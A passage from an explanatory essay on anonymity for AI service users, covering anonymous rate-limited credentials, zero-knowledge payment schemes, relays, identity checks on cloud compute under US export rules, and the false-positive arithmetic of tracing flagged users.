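Newer designs replace many tokens with one credential that a user can show a limited number of times. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) does this with direct anonymous attestation, the scheme that gives a chip the same pseudonym whenever the base is the same. Every message must use a base made up of the current period and a number below a limit. If the limit is 20 an hour, a user has 20 bases each hour, and her messages are unlinkable as long as she uses each base once. A 21st message in the same hour has to reuse a base, so it carries a pseudonym the collector has already seen,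 and the collector can discard it.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a similar credential called ARC. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue one ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 separate tokens of an efficient kind. Checking ARC credentials is slower than checking tokens, so over all 1,000 uses ARC takes the server nearly five times as long in total. That is still less than a millisecond per request, which is trivial compared with running a large language model.

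ARC itself will probably not become a standard. According to IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the working group stopped work on it on 22 July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. That protection matters because a provider can keep its records and try to link them years later.

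A rival design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), keeps a running balance. In a draft from the Internet Research Task Force, a user spends part of her credit and receives the rest back as anonymous change. The provider never sees her balance, only a proof that it is large enough. The provider can also end her access by keeping the change. According to Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Cloudflare and Google were exploring this design as a way to limit AI agents.

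Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests. Suppose each user gets 1,000 credits a day, an ordinary question uses one, and a question that a classifier flags uses 200. Five flagged questions would use up the day's credits, and the provider would not know that the same person had asked all five. An honest user whose question was wrongly flagged would lose some credits but stay anonymous. But the provider has to decide how many credits to deduct, or whether to withhold the remaining ones, at the end of each request. BLAC lets reviewers decide days later, which is closer to how providers investigate misuse now.

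### Paying for prompts with one-time tags

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a February 2026 proposal by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, describes a payment system that combines a limit with a penalty. Crapis leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain on which people can publish programs that hold and pay out money. In their example, a user deposits $100 and makes 500 requests to a language model, and the provider can't link the requests to the deposit or to each other.

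The user's device picks a secret key and puts a scrambled version of it on a public list alongside the deposit. The device numbers each request and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof that its key is on the list and that the deposit covers this many requests at the maximum price. Afterwards, the provider refunds the difference between the maximum and the actual price, and the device adds up the refunds privately. With these refunds, the $100 deposit lasts for nearly 10,000 requests instead of 500 if the maximum is 20 cents and each request actually costs one cent.

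Each request also carries a tag, calculated from the key and the request's number, and a value *y*:

$$y = k + a\,x$$

Each request gives the provider one point on the line *y* = *k* + *ax*, where *k* is the key, *a* depends on the key and the request's number, and *x* depends on the request's text. One point is not enough to find *k*. If the user tries to use the same numbered request twice, the provider sees the same tag twice and has two points on the line. Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3. A request whose *x* is 2 gives 13, and one whose *x* is 5 gives 22. Since *y* rises by 9 when *x* rises by 3, the provider can work out that *a* is 3 and *k* is 7.

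Whoever works out the key can claim the deposit. They can also recalculate the tags of all the user's earlier requests and find her entry on the public list, so the penalty for double spending includes losing her anonymity. A faulty app that reused a number would bring the same penalty on an honest user.

Misuse is a separate problem because someone can pay correctly for help with a weapon. To address it, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit that the provider can destroy but not keep, so the provider has no financial reason to accuse people falsely. Each case is recorded publicly with the tag and optional evidence, so outsiders can see how often a provider destroys deposits. But the proposal doesn't resolve how to find the right deposit, since the tag is meant to hide who made the request. Even if that can be solved, some people would accept losing the deposit.

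### What the bill gives away

Replies to the forum post *ZK API Usage Credits* described several ways to link the requests again. In the most detailed objection, omarespejel, a former machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that the provider sees not only a tag but also the refund, the length of the answer, and how long the model took to start and finish. Grouping many requests by these features could reveal which came from the same person.

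The delay before an answer starts can be especially revealing. Servers save work by reusing partial results when a request begins with text they have processed recently, so a fast start suggests that the request shares its opening with a recent one. In one widely used program, since fixed, this delay distinguished shared openings from new ones almost perfectly, even when only eight tokens (words or parts of words) matched.

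omarespejel proposed selling requests in a few fixed sizes at flat prices, so that all requests of one size look alike on the bill. Four sizes of question and four of answer make 16 classes. This splits the crowd again, into groups of 6,250 if 100,000 people use the classes equally, and the few people who order the longest answers would have far less company. By omarespejel's estimate, unused allowance would add 20–40% to the cost. Another participant put it nearer a hundredfold, because that person's requests cost about a cent on average but needed a budget of more than $5 to cover the longest possible answer.

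In one version of the design, each user sent the provider an encrypted total of her refunds, which the provider had signed during her previous request. The provider could have recognised this total and linked each request to the one before. After omarespejel pointed this out, Crapis changed the design so that the total looks different each time.

Later objections in *ZK API Usage Credits* concern the deposit. It is public, so if a developer pays in $100 and a new anonymous customer starts work minutes later, an observer can guess that they are the same person. A user might also take some answers and then deliberately break the rules to try to reclaim her own deposit before the provider collects its payment. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes a simpler design that replaces most of this machinery with blind signatures and Privacy Pass.

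### What the network hides and the prompt reveals

None of these credentials hides the user's internet address. Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in *CAnonize*, their 2026 scheme for anonymous surveys, and leave addresses and timing to separate tools such as Tor.

Some services already relay chats for their users. *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024) includes a survey, updated in May 2025, in which three of ten popular chatbots always required a login and the other seven required one for full use. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai and AnonChatGPT required no login, and they forwarded prompts to the model so that its provider did not deal with the user directly. Duck.ai had about 400,000 visitors a month and AnonChatGPT about 38,000, but in any given hour Duck.ai had only about 1,900 visits and AnonChatGPT 63. The operator of a relay can see each visitor's IP address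 unless the visitor also uses something like Tor, so she may not be anonymous to the operator at all.

ProxyGPT uses volunteers who submit strangers' prompts through their own chatbot accounts, so the provider sees a registered account that belongs to the volunteer, not the person asking. This adds less than ten seconds to an answer on average. If a stranger asks for something forbidden, the volunteer may lose the account, so the volunteer's browser can run a safety model to screen requests first.

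Confidential computing hides the prompt rather than the user's identity. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp run the model in sealed hardware, which is meant to keep the companies' staff from reading requests. Users still have to trust the company and its hardware, and physical attacks in 2025 showed that someone with access to a server can forge the reports meant to prove it is secure. The provider also can't monitor requests unless its monitoring software runs inside the sealed hardware. Encryption that needs no trusted hardware is still far too slow for chat. One of the best systems took eight minutes to produce one token with a small model.

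With a relay or an anonymous credential, the model's provider still reads the prompt. If the nurse names her hospital, her ward and an unusual drug, the text alone may identify her, as it did some of the professionals in Anthropic's interviews. A participant in the forum discussion suggested running a small model on the user's own device to clean up prompts before they are sent. They also argued that anonymous payment is worthwhile even if the text and timing link 80% of someone's requests, because the remaining 20%, perhaps on a different subject, stay separate. That is a fair argument for someone with one secret among many dull questions, but it is weaker if the secret is in the 80%.

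### Misuse that shows only across many requests

The main objection to unlinkable requests is that some misuse shows only in a pattern of requests. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on how AI agents could sign in to websites anonymously, acknowledges that its approach allows limits on each agent but not lists of banned or approved users or audits of an agent's behaviour. Cloudflare also warns that blocking someone because of a single request is risky, since an attack may become visible only over many.

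A provider is much worse at detecting misuse if it can't link questions to the same person. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of the questions in a harmful project and 2% of everyone else's. A single flag raises the odds that a question came from a harmful project only fivefold. If the provider can link 20 questions to each person and acts on three or more flags, it acts against 32% of people with harmful projects and 0.7% of others, a ratio of about 46 to 1.

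One reply is to let the provider link a user's requests for a short time. With a daily pseudonym, for example, it could see everything one anonymous person asked that day, and would start from nothing the next morning. The longer the pseudonym lasts, the more the provider can notice and the fewer people the user hides among. The table uses 100,000 users who are each online 30% of the time, and an observer who has the provider's records and also knows who was online when:

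| Requests stay linkable for | Separate times online | What the provider can notice | Other users who fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | A project within one chat | 30,000 |
| One day | 4 | A project spread over the day's chats | 810 |
| Three days | 12 | A project that takes several days | Fewer than one |

The table suggests that a pseudonym lasting a month would protect almost nobody against an observer who is well informed about who is online. Most observers know much less, but a pseudonym that lasts for one conversation, or at most a day, still seems a sensible compromise.

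Pseudonyms do not help when the pattern is spread over many accounts, as in the keyword operation that Anthropic found with Clio. A provider could still find the pattern by reading the requests and grouping similar ones. With BLAC, it could then put the ticket from every conversation in the group on the blocklist, which would disable all the accounts involved without revealing who held them. Five hundred such tickets would add about 1.4 seconds to every sign-in on the hardware used in the original tests. Honest users who had made similar requests would also lose access and would find it hard to appeal without giving up their anonymity.

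Per-user limits slow down anyone who needs to make many requests. At 50 requests a day, a job that takes 1,000 requests lasts 20 days, though someone with 20 credentials could finish it in one. For AI agents, a limit on computing time or credits would be better than a limit on requests, because one instruction can set off hours of work. Any such limit depends on stopping people from collecting credentials, which requires some check when they join.

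Whether blocking a user is enough depends on how much harm they can do first. Spam, bulk fraud, the resale of access and large networks of fake accounts need a steady supply of requests, so losing access stops them. But someone may want only one good answer about making a pathogen more transmissible, or one working piece of malware, and then being blocked the next day doesn't matter to them. A model or classifier has to refuse such requests before they are answered, and it can check an anonymous prompt as well as a signed one. If it fails in an anonymous system, the provider has the text of the request and a ticket it can ban, but no name to give the police.

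## What do identity checks on AI accounts and cloud compute do to anonymity?

Anonymous limits and blocklists need some check when people join. The most familiar kind is a know-your-customer rule, which requires verifying who a customer is before serving them. Under such rules, banks have for decades asked for identity documents, found out who owns a company that wants an account, and reported suspicious payments.

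Governments and companies are now applying identity checks to AI. Some rules cover firms that rent out enough computing power ("compute") to train a model, and AI companies have begun checking some of the people who use their finished models. The effect on anonymity differs greatly between the two, because a popular chatbot may have 100 million users, while very few customers can afford to rent 10,000 chips.

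### The case for checking who rents compute

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for identity checks on cloud compute customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). US export controls restricted where companies could ship advanced chips but did little to restrict who could rent time on them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one located in another country.

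Egan and Heim argued that renting out compute is easier to control precisely than selling chips. A cloud company knows how much compute each customer uses because it bills for it, and it can cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it. They proposed that cloud companies verify customers above a certain amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change with the technology so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. In 2024 Heim, Egan and others suggested in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could also verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules.

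Checking identity only above a compute threshold is good for privacy, because most customers never have to show a document. But a customer can stay below the threshold by splitting a job among several cloud companies, much as some US bank customers split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. Nobody can add up the pieces without linking them to the same customer.

### The 2024 proposal had no minimum for identity checks

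The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) combined identity checks with reports on large training runs. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to check the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.

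US customers were exempt, but a provider first had to establish that a customer was American, so Americans would probably have had to provide some evidence too.

The proposal would have required the provider to record the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, as well as the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with the date and time of each access. The provider would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The records would have contained the data an intersection attack needs, already linked to names.

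The reports on training runs had a narrower scope. Under the proposal, a provider would have had 15 days to report any deal in which a foreign customer could train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the chip type and the customer's security practices. The proposal left the threshold for "large" to later rules. The 2023 executive order behind these reports had provisionally set it at 10²⁶ operations.

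The proposal appears never to have become binding. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and there is no sign that the department has finalised it since. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the identity checks also rest on an order from January 2021, so the department could return to them without the training reports.

### The rule of November 2026

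The US now regulates remote access mainly through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, while still open to public comment. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if the seller knows that the data centre will directly or indirectly give significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A data centre that takes on such a customer after it has its chips also needs a licence.

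"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H200s. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer are needed to reach the threshold. The total covers data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer's computing over several buildings.

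This threshold is far below what it takes to train the largest models. Running nonstop at full speed, 760 H200s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in 90 days would take at least 13,000 H200s.

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership by someone in an embargoed country or Macau. A data centre cannot identify its Chinese-owned customers without checking who owns the others, so in practice it has to investigate every large customer. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, so an operator relying on this exemption has to know what the customer is doing as well as who it is.

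Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they face future export restrictions. Some news reports got these details wrong. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, said that the 90 days applied to companies with pending chip sales and that the affected data centres were in the embargoed countries themselves.

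Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the US. That exemption depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), so the government learns about large customers from both these reports and licence applications.

### Identity checks for using a model

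None of this affects the nurse, who uses somebody else's model and rents no chips. But AI companies have started to check some of their own users. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy of asking some users with flagged accounts to provide a government identity document and a selfie. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government document before using some of its more advanced models through its API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. OpenAI also checks identity before it relaxes some restrictions for people who do security work.

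An identity check adds little to what a provider knows about someone who pays by card under their own name, because their anonymity set against that provider is already one. People who use a free account, a throwaway email address and Tor lose the most anonymity. The provider may have had no idea who they were until they submitted an identity document.

Identity checks can also protect honest users. Suppose an attacker wants to surround one target with planted conversations in a published cluster of 50. If every account had to belong to a different verified person, the attacker would need 49 people willing to lend their documents. Checking only flagged accounts doesn't provide this protection, because an attacker with 49 ordinary medical conversations would probably never be flagged.

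### Documents that thieves can copy

The standard objection to identity checks is that companies sometimes fail to protect the documents they collect. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed in a breach at an outside customer support company. Many of these users had sent the photos to challenge a decision about their age. In July 2025 Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, leaked about 72,000 images. About 13,000 of them were selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification. Tea had left them in an old storage system.

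Neither company trained AI models, but both cases are relevant to identity checks on AI accounts. Tea's members were anonymous to one another, and the breach exposed the faces and documents of people who had joined expecting that anonymity. Discord's case shows that having a contractor handle identity checks doesn't remove the risk of a breach.

A stolen list of people who have verified their identity with a chatbot reveals little if 100 million people are on it. But if the company verifies only flagged accounts, the list identifies people the company once suspected. If the thief also takes the conversations, each one is linked to a passport.

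The longer a company keeps identity documents, the more of them a breach can expose. A company that checks 100,000 people a month holds about 100,000 scans at any time if it deletes each one after 30 days, and 2.4 million if it keeps them for two years. The 2024 proposal would have let providers keep "a copy or description" of each document, so they would not have needed to store scans. A line recording that somebody checked a passport would have been enough, although the name and address would still have been on file.

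### How many customers can there be?

Suppose a cloud company stops recording names and identifies each customer only by a random number. An observer who knows how many chips a customer uses can still reduce the number of possible customers, because a company with *C* chips for rent can have at most *C*/*m* customers using *m* or more of them at once.

The table applies this to a company with 200,000 chips and to a hypothetical world market of ten million rentable chips, where each chip is about as fast as an H200.

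| Chips the customer uses | Most possible customers, one company | Most possible customers, whole market |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 25,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 760 (the 2026 threshold) | 263 | 13,200 |
| 13,000 (10²⁶ operations in 90 days) | 15 | 770 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 100 |

These are upper limits. A company reaches them only if it has rented out every chip and no customer has more than the minimum, but real customers rent very different amounts. Suppose that one customer rents 100,000 of the company's chips, another rents 40,000, ten rent 4,000 each, and small customers share the rest. Only twelve customers are then above the 2026 threshold, instead of 263. If an observer learns that a suspicious job ran on one of these twelve customers' 180,000 chips, and each chip is equally likely to have run it, the effective size of the set is about 4.5. Guessing the largest customer would be right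 56% of the time. If the observer also knows that the job used 5,000 chips, only the two largest customers remain as candidates.

Other details, such as the region, the type of chip and the customer's active weeks, shrink the set further. A very large rental is also hard to keep secret. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, had rented 18 megawatts from the data centre owner DayOne in Malaysia. DayOne's lenders knew that it was cutting ties, and the press found out soon afterwards. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of servers and cooling, 18 megawatts is enough for 12,000 chips, or about 16 times the new threshold.

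So a name adds little to what a well-informed observer can already work out about a customer of that size, and removing it protects little. Such customers also need anonymity less than the nurse does. They are companies, and they mostly risk commercial harm, for instance if a rival finds out that a start-up has begun a big training run. The cloud company could guard against that by keeping its records confidential.

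A single company could have up to 25,000 customers who each rent one server, and some will be individuals or small research groups with good reasons for privacy. The 2024 proposal would have checked these customers' identities too. That makes it worse for anonymity than the 2026 rule, which looks into ownership much more deeply but only starts at 760 chips.

### Checking identity once

For ordinary users, there is a compromise between a named account and no check at all. Somebody checks the nurse's identity when she joins, and she is anonymous whenever she uses the service:

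1. She shows her passport to a checker, ideally an organisation separate from the AI provider.
2. The checker makes sure that she has not already joined, and issues a credential without seeing the secret inside it.
3. With each conversation, her device proves that it holds a valid credential. It can do this with a group signature if someone is to be able to trace her, or with an anonymous token if not.
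4. Her device adds a pseudonym that stays the same for one day, so the provider can limit her use or block her.

| Observer | Named account | One check at joining |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Her name and her requests | Her requests |
| Checker | – | Her name, and that she joined |
| Thief with the provider's records | Her name and her requests | Her requests |
| Court with everyone's records | Her name and her requests | Her requests, and a list of members |

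If a million people have joined, the credential gives the nurse an anonymity set of a million, even against a court that has both sets of records. The court could narrow that set by looking at her internet address, online times and prompts, and the figure does not hold against an opener.

The anonymity set is much smaller for specialised models. If 2,000 people have passed a check for a model that helps with security testing, and 1% of them are using it at a given moment, a request comes from one of about 20 people. A company could enlarge the set by giving everyone the same kind of credential, but then the credential could not show who is allowed to use the specialised model.

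Anonymous use also makes it harder to follow up on flagged requests. Anthropic can ask the holder of a flagged account for a document. A provider that sees only a pseudonym can refuse service until the user gets a new credential from the checker. The checker then learns that this person was flagged, though not what she asked. If 40 people renew on the same day, anyone who combines the provider's and checker's records can narrow a flagged request to those 40 people.

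A member who loses the phone holding her credential needs a new one, but the checker can't simply cancel the old credential because it never saw the secret inside. Somebody could falsely report a loss and end up with two credentials. If credentials expire every month, each false report gives at most a month of extra use.

Members can also sell or lend their credentials, and the check at joining doesn't prevent this. Named accounts have the same problem, but the provider can notice that an account registered to a retired teacher is sending requests around the clock. With daily pseudonyms, the provider sees only one day of heavy use at a time and has no registration to compare it with.

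### When proof of membership is not enough

A credential of this kind proves that somebody has checked the holder, but the export rules also depend on who owns the customer and who will end up using the computing power. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from May already required a licence for advanced chips intended for a company whose ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. A legal summary on Mondaq concludes that a seller must find out where the customer's parent has its headquarters before shipping.

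Cryptography can deal with part of this. The checker could certify that the customer's ultimate parent is outside the embargoed countries and Macau, and the customer could prove this without giving a name. If 95% of customers can supply this proof, an observer learns less than a tenth of a bit about any of them from it. Customers could also be checked against a blacklist without giving their names. Malaysia has advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). A customer could prove that it is none of the seven the way an Intel chip proves that it did not make a listed signature.

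Ownership can change after the check. This is manageable if the proof has an expiry date, though a takeover could still go unnoticed until then. Resale is a harder problem, because a customer may satisfy every condition and then pass the computing power to someone who does not. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips at another Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Speedmatrix, the data centre's customer, belonged to a Singaporean group, so a proof that its ultimate parent was outside China might have been accurate even though the reported user was Chinese.

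A name would not have revealed Alibaba either, but a data centre that knows its customer's name can look up the company's owners, ask what the company sells and to whom, and notice when a newspaper reports something odd about it. It cannot begin these checks with only a valid proof.

The rule as published also requires the data centre itself to investigate, though the bureau could decide to accept an independent checker's certificate instead. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. An operator that set up its systems to avoid learning who its largest customers were would risk that inference. The 2024 proposal was stricter, requiring a provider to form a reasonable belief that it knew each foreign customer's true identity.

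That proposal would have allowed the department to exempt a cloud company from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme to detect and prevent abuse. Working with other companies to detect misuse through privacy-protecting methods would have counted in the company's favour, and an anonymous credential might have fitted into such a programme. Even an exempt company would still have needed customers' names for its reports on large training runs.

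A January 2026 rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule's conditions cover the buyer's own know-your-customer procedures for keeping unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

A workable rule would require customers above a threshold, such as 760 chips, to give their names, and let smaller ones prove only that somebody has checked their identity. A customer could easily evade this by renting 700 chips from each of ten companies. Fixed-base pseudonyms, like those that would let a regulator count chips, could help. If every cloud company used the same base for a given month, the companies could add up a customer's chips without knowing its name. But they could also see which other clouds an honest small customer was using that month.

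This only counts credentials, though. A corporate group with ten subsidiaries would look like ten customers unless the checker gave the whole group a single credential. To do that, the checker would have to trace who owns whom, which the November rule already requires of data centres.

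## How often would tracing expose the wrong person, and who should be allowed to do it?

A group signature with an opener can ensure that the name it reveals belongs to the person who signed the request, but a classifier or human reviewer must still decide whether the request should be traced. When real misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier or reviewer can flag mostly innocent people.

### 950 misusers and 100,000 others

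As an illustration, suppose an AI service has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them (1 in 100,000) use it to prepare serious harm. Suppose also that, over a month, a monitor flags 95% of these misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 misusers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be misusers. Tracing everyone flagged would expose about 105 innocent people for each misuser.

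The monitor is effective, since a flag raises the chance that someone is a misuser from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106. But most flagged people would still be innocent, because that starting chance is so low. If 1 in 1,000 users were a misuser, almost half of the flagged people would be misusers. Nobody knows the real share of misusers, so a provider can't tell from the number of flags how often they are correct.

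Human reviewers would remove most of the errors, but not enough. If they judged 99% of the flagged cases correctly, they would pass along about 940 misusers and 1,000 innocent people. To do this, they would have to read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people.

### Three flags from the same person

Now suppose that the opener may act only after three flags, and that the flags are independent, meaning that one false alarm does not make the next any likelier. The numbers of misusers and innocent people who remain are

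$$1{,}000\times 0.95^3\approx 857 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100{,}000{,}000\times 0.001^3 = 0.1$$

The opener gives up 93 misusers and almost never exposes anyone else.

It is unrealistic to assume that a user's false alarms are independent, because whatever causes one usually lasts. A security researcher asks every working day about ways to break into computers. A doctor may keep asking about lethal doses, and a crime novelist about hiding a body. Suppose that 100,000 of the users do work like this, and that it sets off the monitor half the time. They account for 50,000 of the false flags. If the other 99.9 million users account for another 50,000, the monitor's overall error rate is still 0.1%.

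| Flags required | Misusers left | Innocent people left, if flags are independent | Innocent people left, if half the false flags fall on 100,000 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 857 | 0.1 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 774 | Almost none | 3,100 |
| 10 | 599 | Almost none | 98 |

With three flags, the opener would still expose about 15 innocent people for each misuser. With ten flags, most of the people exposed would be misusers, but the opener would miss 40% of misusers, as well as anyone who needed only one dangerous answer.

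Classifier flags can fall very unevenly across users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting dangerous help from its models. When the researchers counted testers' attacks on the system, they included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% in ordinary use, a hundred times lower. The testers were doing legitimate work, but judged by their flags alone, they would have looked like the worst misusers on the service.

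OpenAI has also begun to count repeated flags. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A thriller writer could easily reach that limit. A short pause would be a tolerable result of that mistake, but a police visit would not, so the same number of flags should not trigger both.

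### What companies publish about their mistakes

The most useful figure would be the share of people reported to the police who turned out to be harmless. No major AI company is known to publish it, but refusal rates and bans give some idea.

The 0.05% refusal rate is half the 0.1% error rate in the example, but it applies to requests, not people. Someone who sends 20 requests a day, or 600 a month, would have a 26% chance of at least one refusal that month if refusals fell at random. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a 0.05% rate would mean 1.25 million refusals a day. Some of these would be real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals is a little lower. A refusal does very little harm to an honest user, but no company could have people investigate a million a day.

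Bans are a harsher step, and Anthropic publishes how many it makes and how often it reverses them. The latest figures come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub and the oldest from Anthropic (2025). *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, reproduces the figures for the period in between.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
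|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, if its reviewers were right to reverse those bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, though some of them will have given up. Appeals succeeded about three times as often as before, which could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

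We can learn little about dangerous users from these numbers, because the total includes every kind of violation, including using Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. If Anthropic had reported all 11.4 million to the police, nearly all of the reports would have wasted police time.

### Apple's threshold of 30

In 2021 Apple designed a system that would have kept suspicions secret until there were enough of them. It was meant to find images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple knew who owned each account, so the system would not have hidden users in a crowd. It would have hidden whether they had any matches. As Apple (2021) describes it, the system had four steps:

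1. The phone calculates a number called a NeuralHash from each photo before uploading it. Cropping a photo or changing its colours should leave the number the same. The phone compares it with an encrypted list of the numbers of known abuse images.
2. The phone uploads an encrypted "voucher" with the photo. It contains the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy. Neither the user nor the phone learns the result.
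3. Each matching voucher gives Apple one share of a key. With 29 shares, Apple's servers learn nothing. With 30, they can open the matching vouchers but no others.
4. Apple's reviewers look at the low-resolution copies. If they confirm the match, they disable the account and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police.

The phone would also upload some dummy vouchers, so that Apple could not count the matches of anyone below the threshold.

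Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and got three false matches. If a billion people had 10,000 photos each, and a single match were enough to expose someone, that rate would wrongly expose about 300,000 people. Apple's calculation assumed a higher rate of one false match in a million photos. That is about 33 times the measured rate, though Apple called the margin two orders of magnitude. Apple then set the number of matches needed to flag an account so that the chance of wrongly flagging one would be below one in a trillion. Its *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes that figure as a yearly rate.

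If false matches are independent and occur once per million photos, a threshold of 30 keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos. But people often take a dozen nearly identical pictures of the same scene, and if one matches by accident, the others may too. Somebody could also frame a user by getting 30 altered images into their library. Apple relied on human reviewers to catch such cases.

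Critics objected mainly to the power to scan, not the error rate. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that scanning on people's own devices creates serious risks for society as a whole and that it can fail, be evaded and be abused. Apple's threshold limited what its servers could read, but not what somebody might put on the list of images to scan for. Apple could not inspect the original images, and it acknowledged in its own analysis that an organisation might add others by mistake or under pressure. It therefore planned to use only entries supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments.

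That was a reasonable answer to one government secretly tampering with the list, but not to a law openly requiring Apple to look for something else. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. The following year Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, explained why in a letter to a child-safety group. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that he warned of "bulk surveillance" and of demands to search other encrypted messaging systems. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) quotes the conclusion that the plan was not practical "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Apple had defended the design in detail in 2021, so its change of mind is strong evidence for the critics.

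Matching against a list still works well for AI services that receive images. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matches with known images. But lists work badly for typed requests, so the low error rates of image matching do not apply to text.

### How AI users lose their anonymity now

Companies that already know their users' names need no opener to identify them. Police can ask these companies for records, but in the US they generally need a search warrant from a judge to get the content of chats. OpenAI's figures show that police requests are rising quickly, and the later figures are in its *Trust & transparency*.

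| Type of request to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details without content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI also reports the results for 2025. It gave data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, which covered 84 accounts, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic reports US national security demands only as a range, which was 0–99 for 2024.

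Companies report far more users than governments ask about. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests, though several reports can concern the same person. OpenAI explains that such reports may identify the user and that NCMEC passes them to the police.

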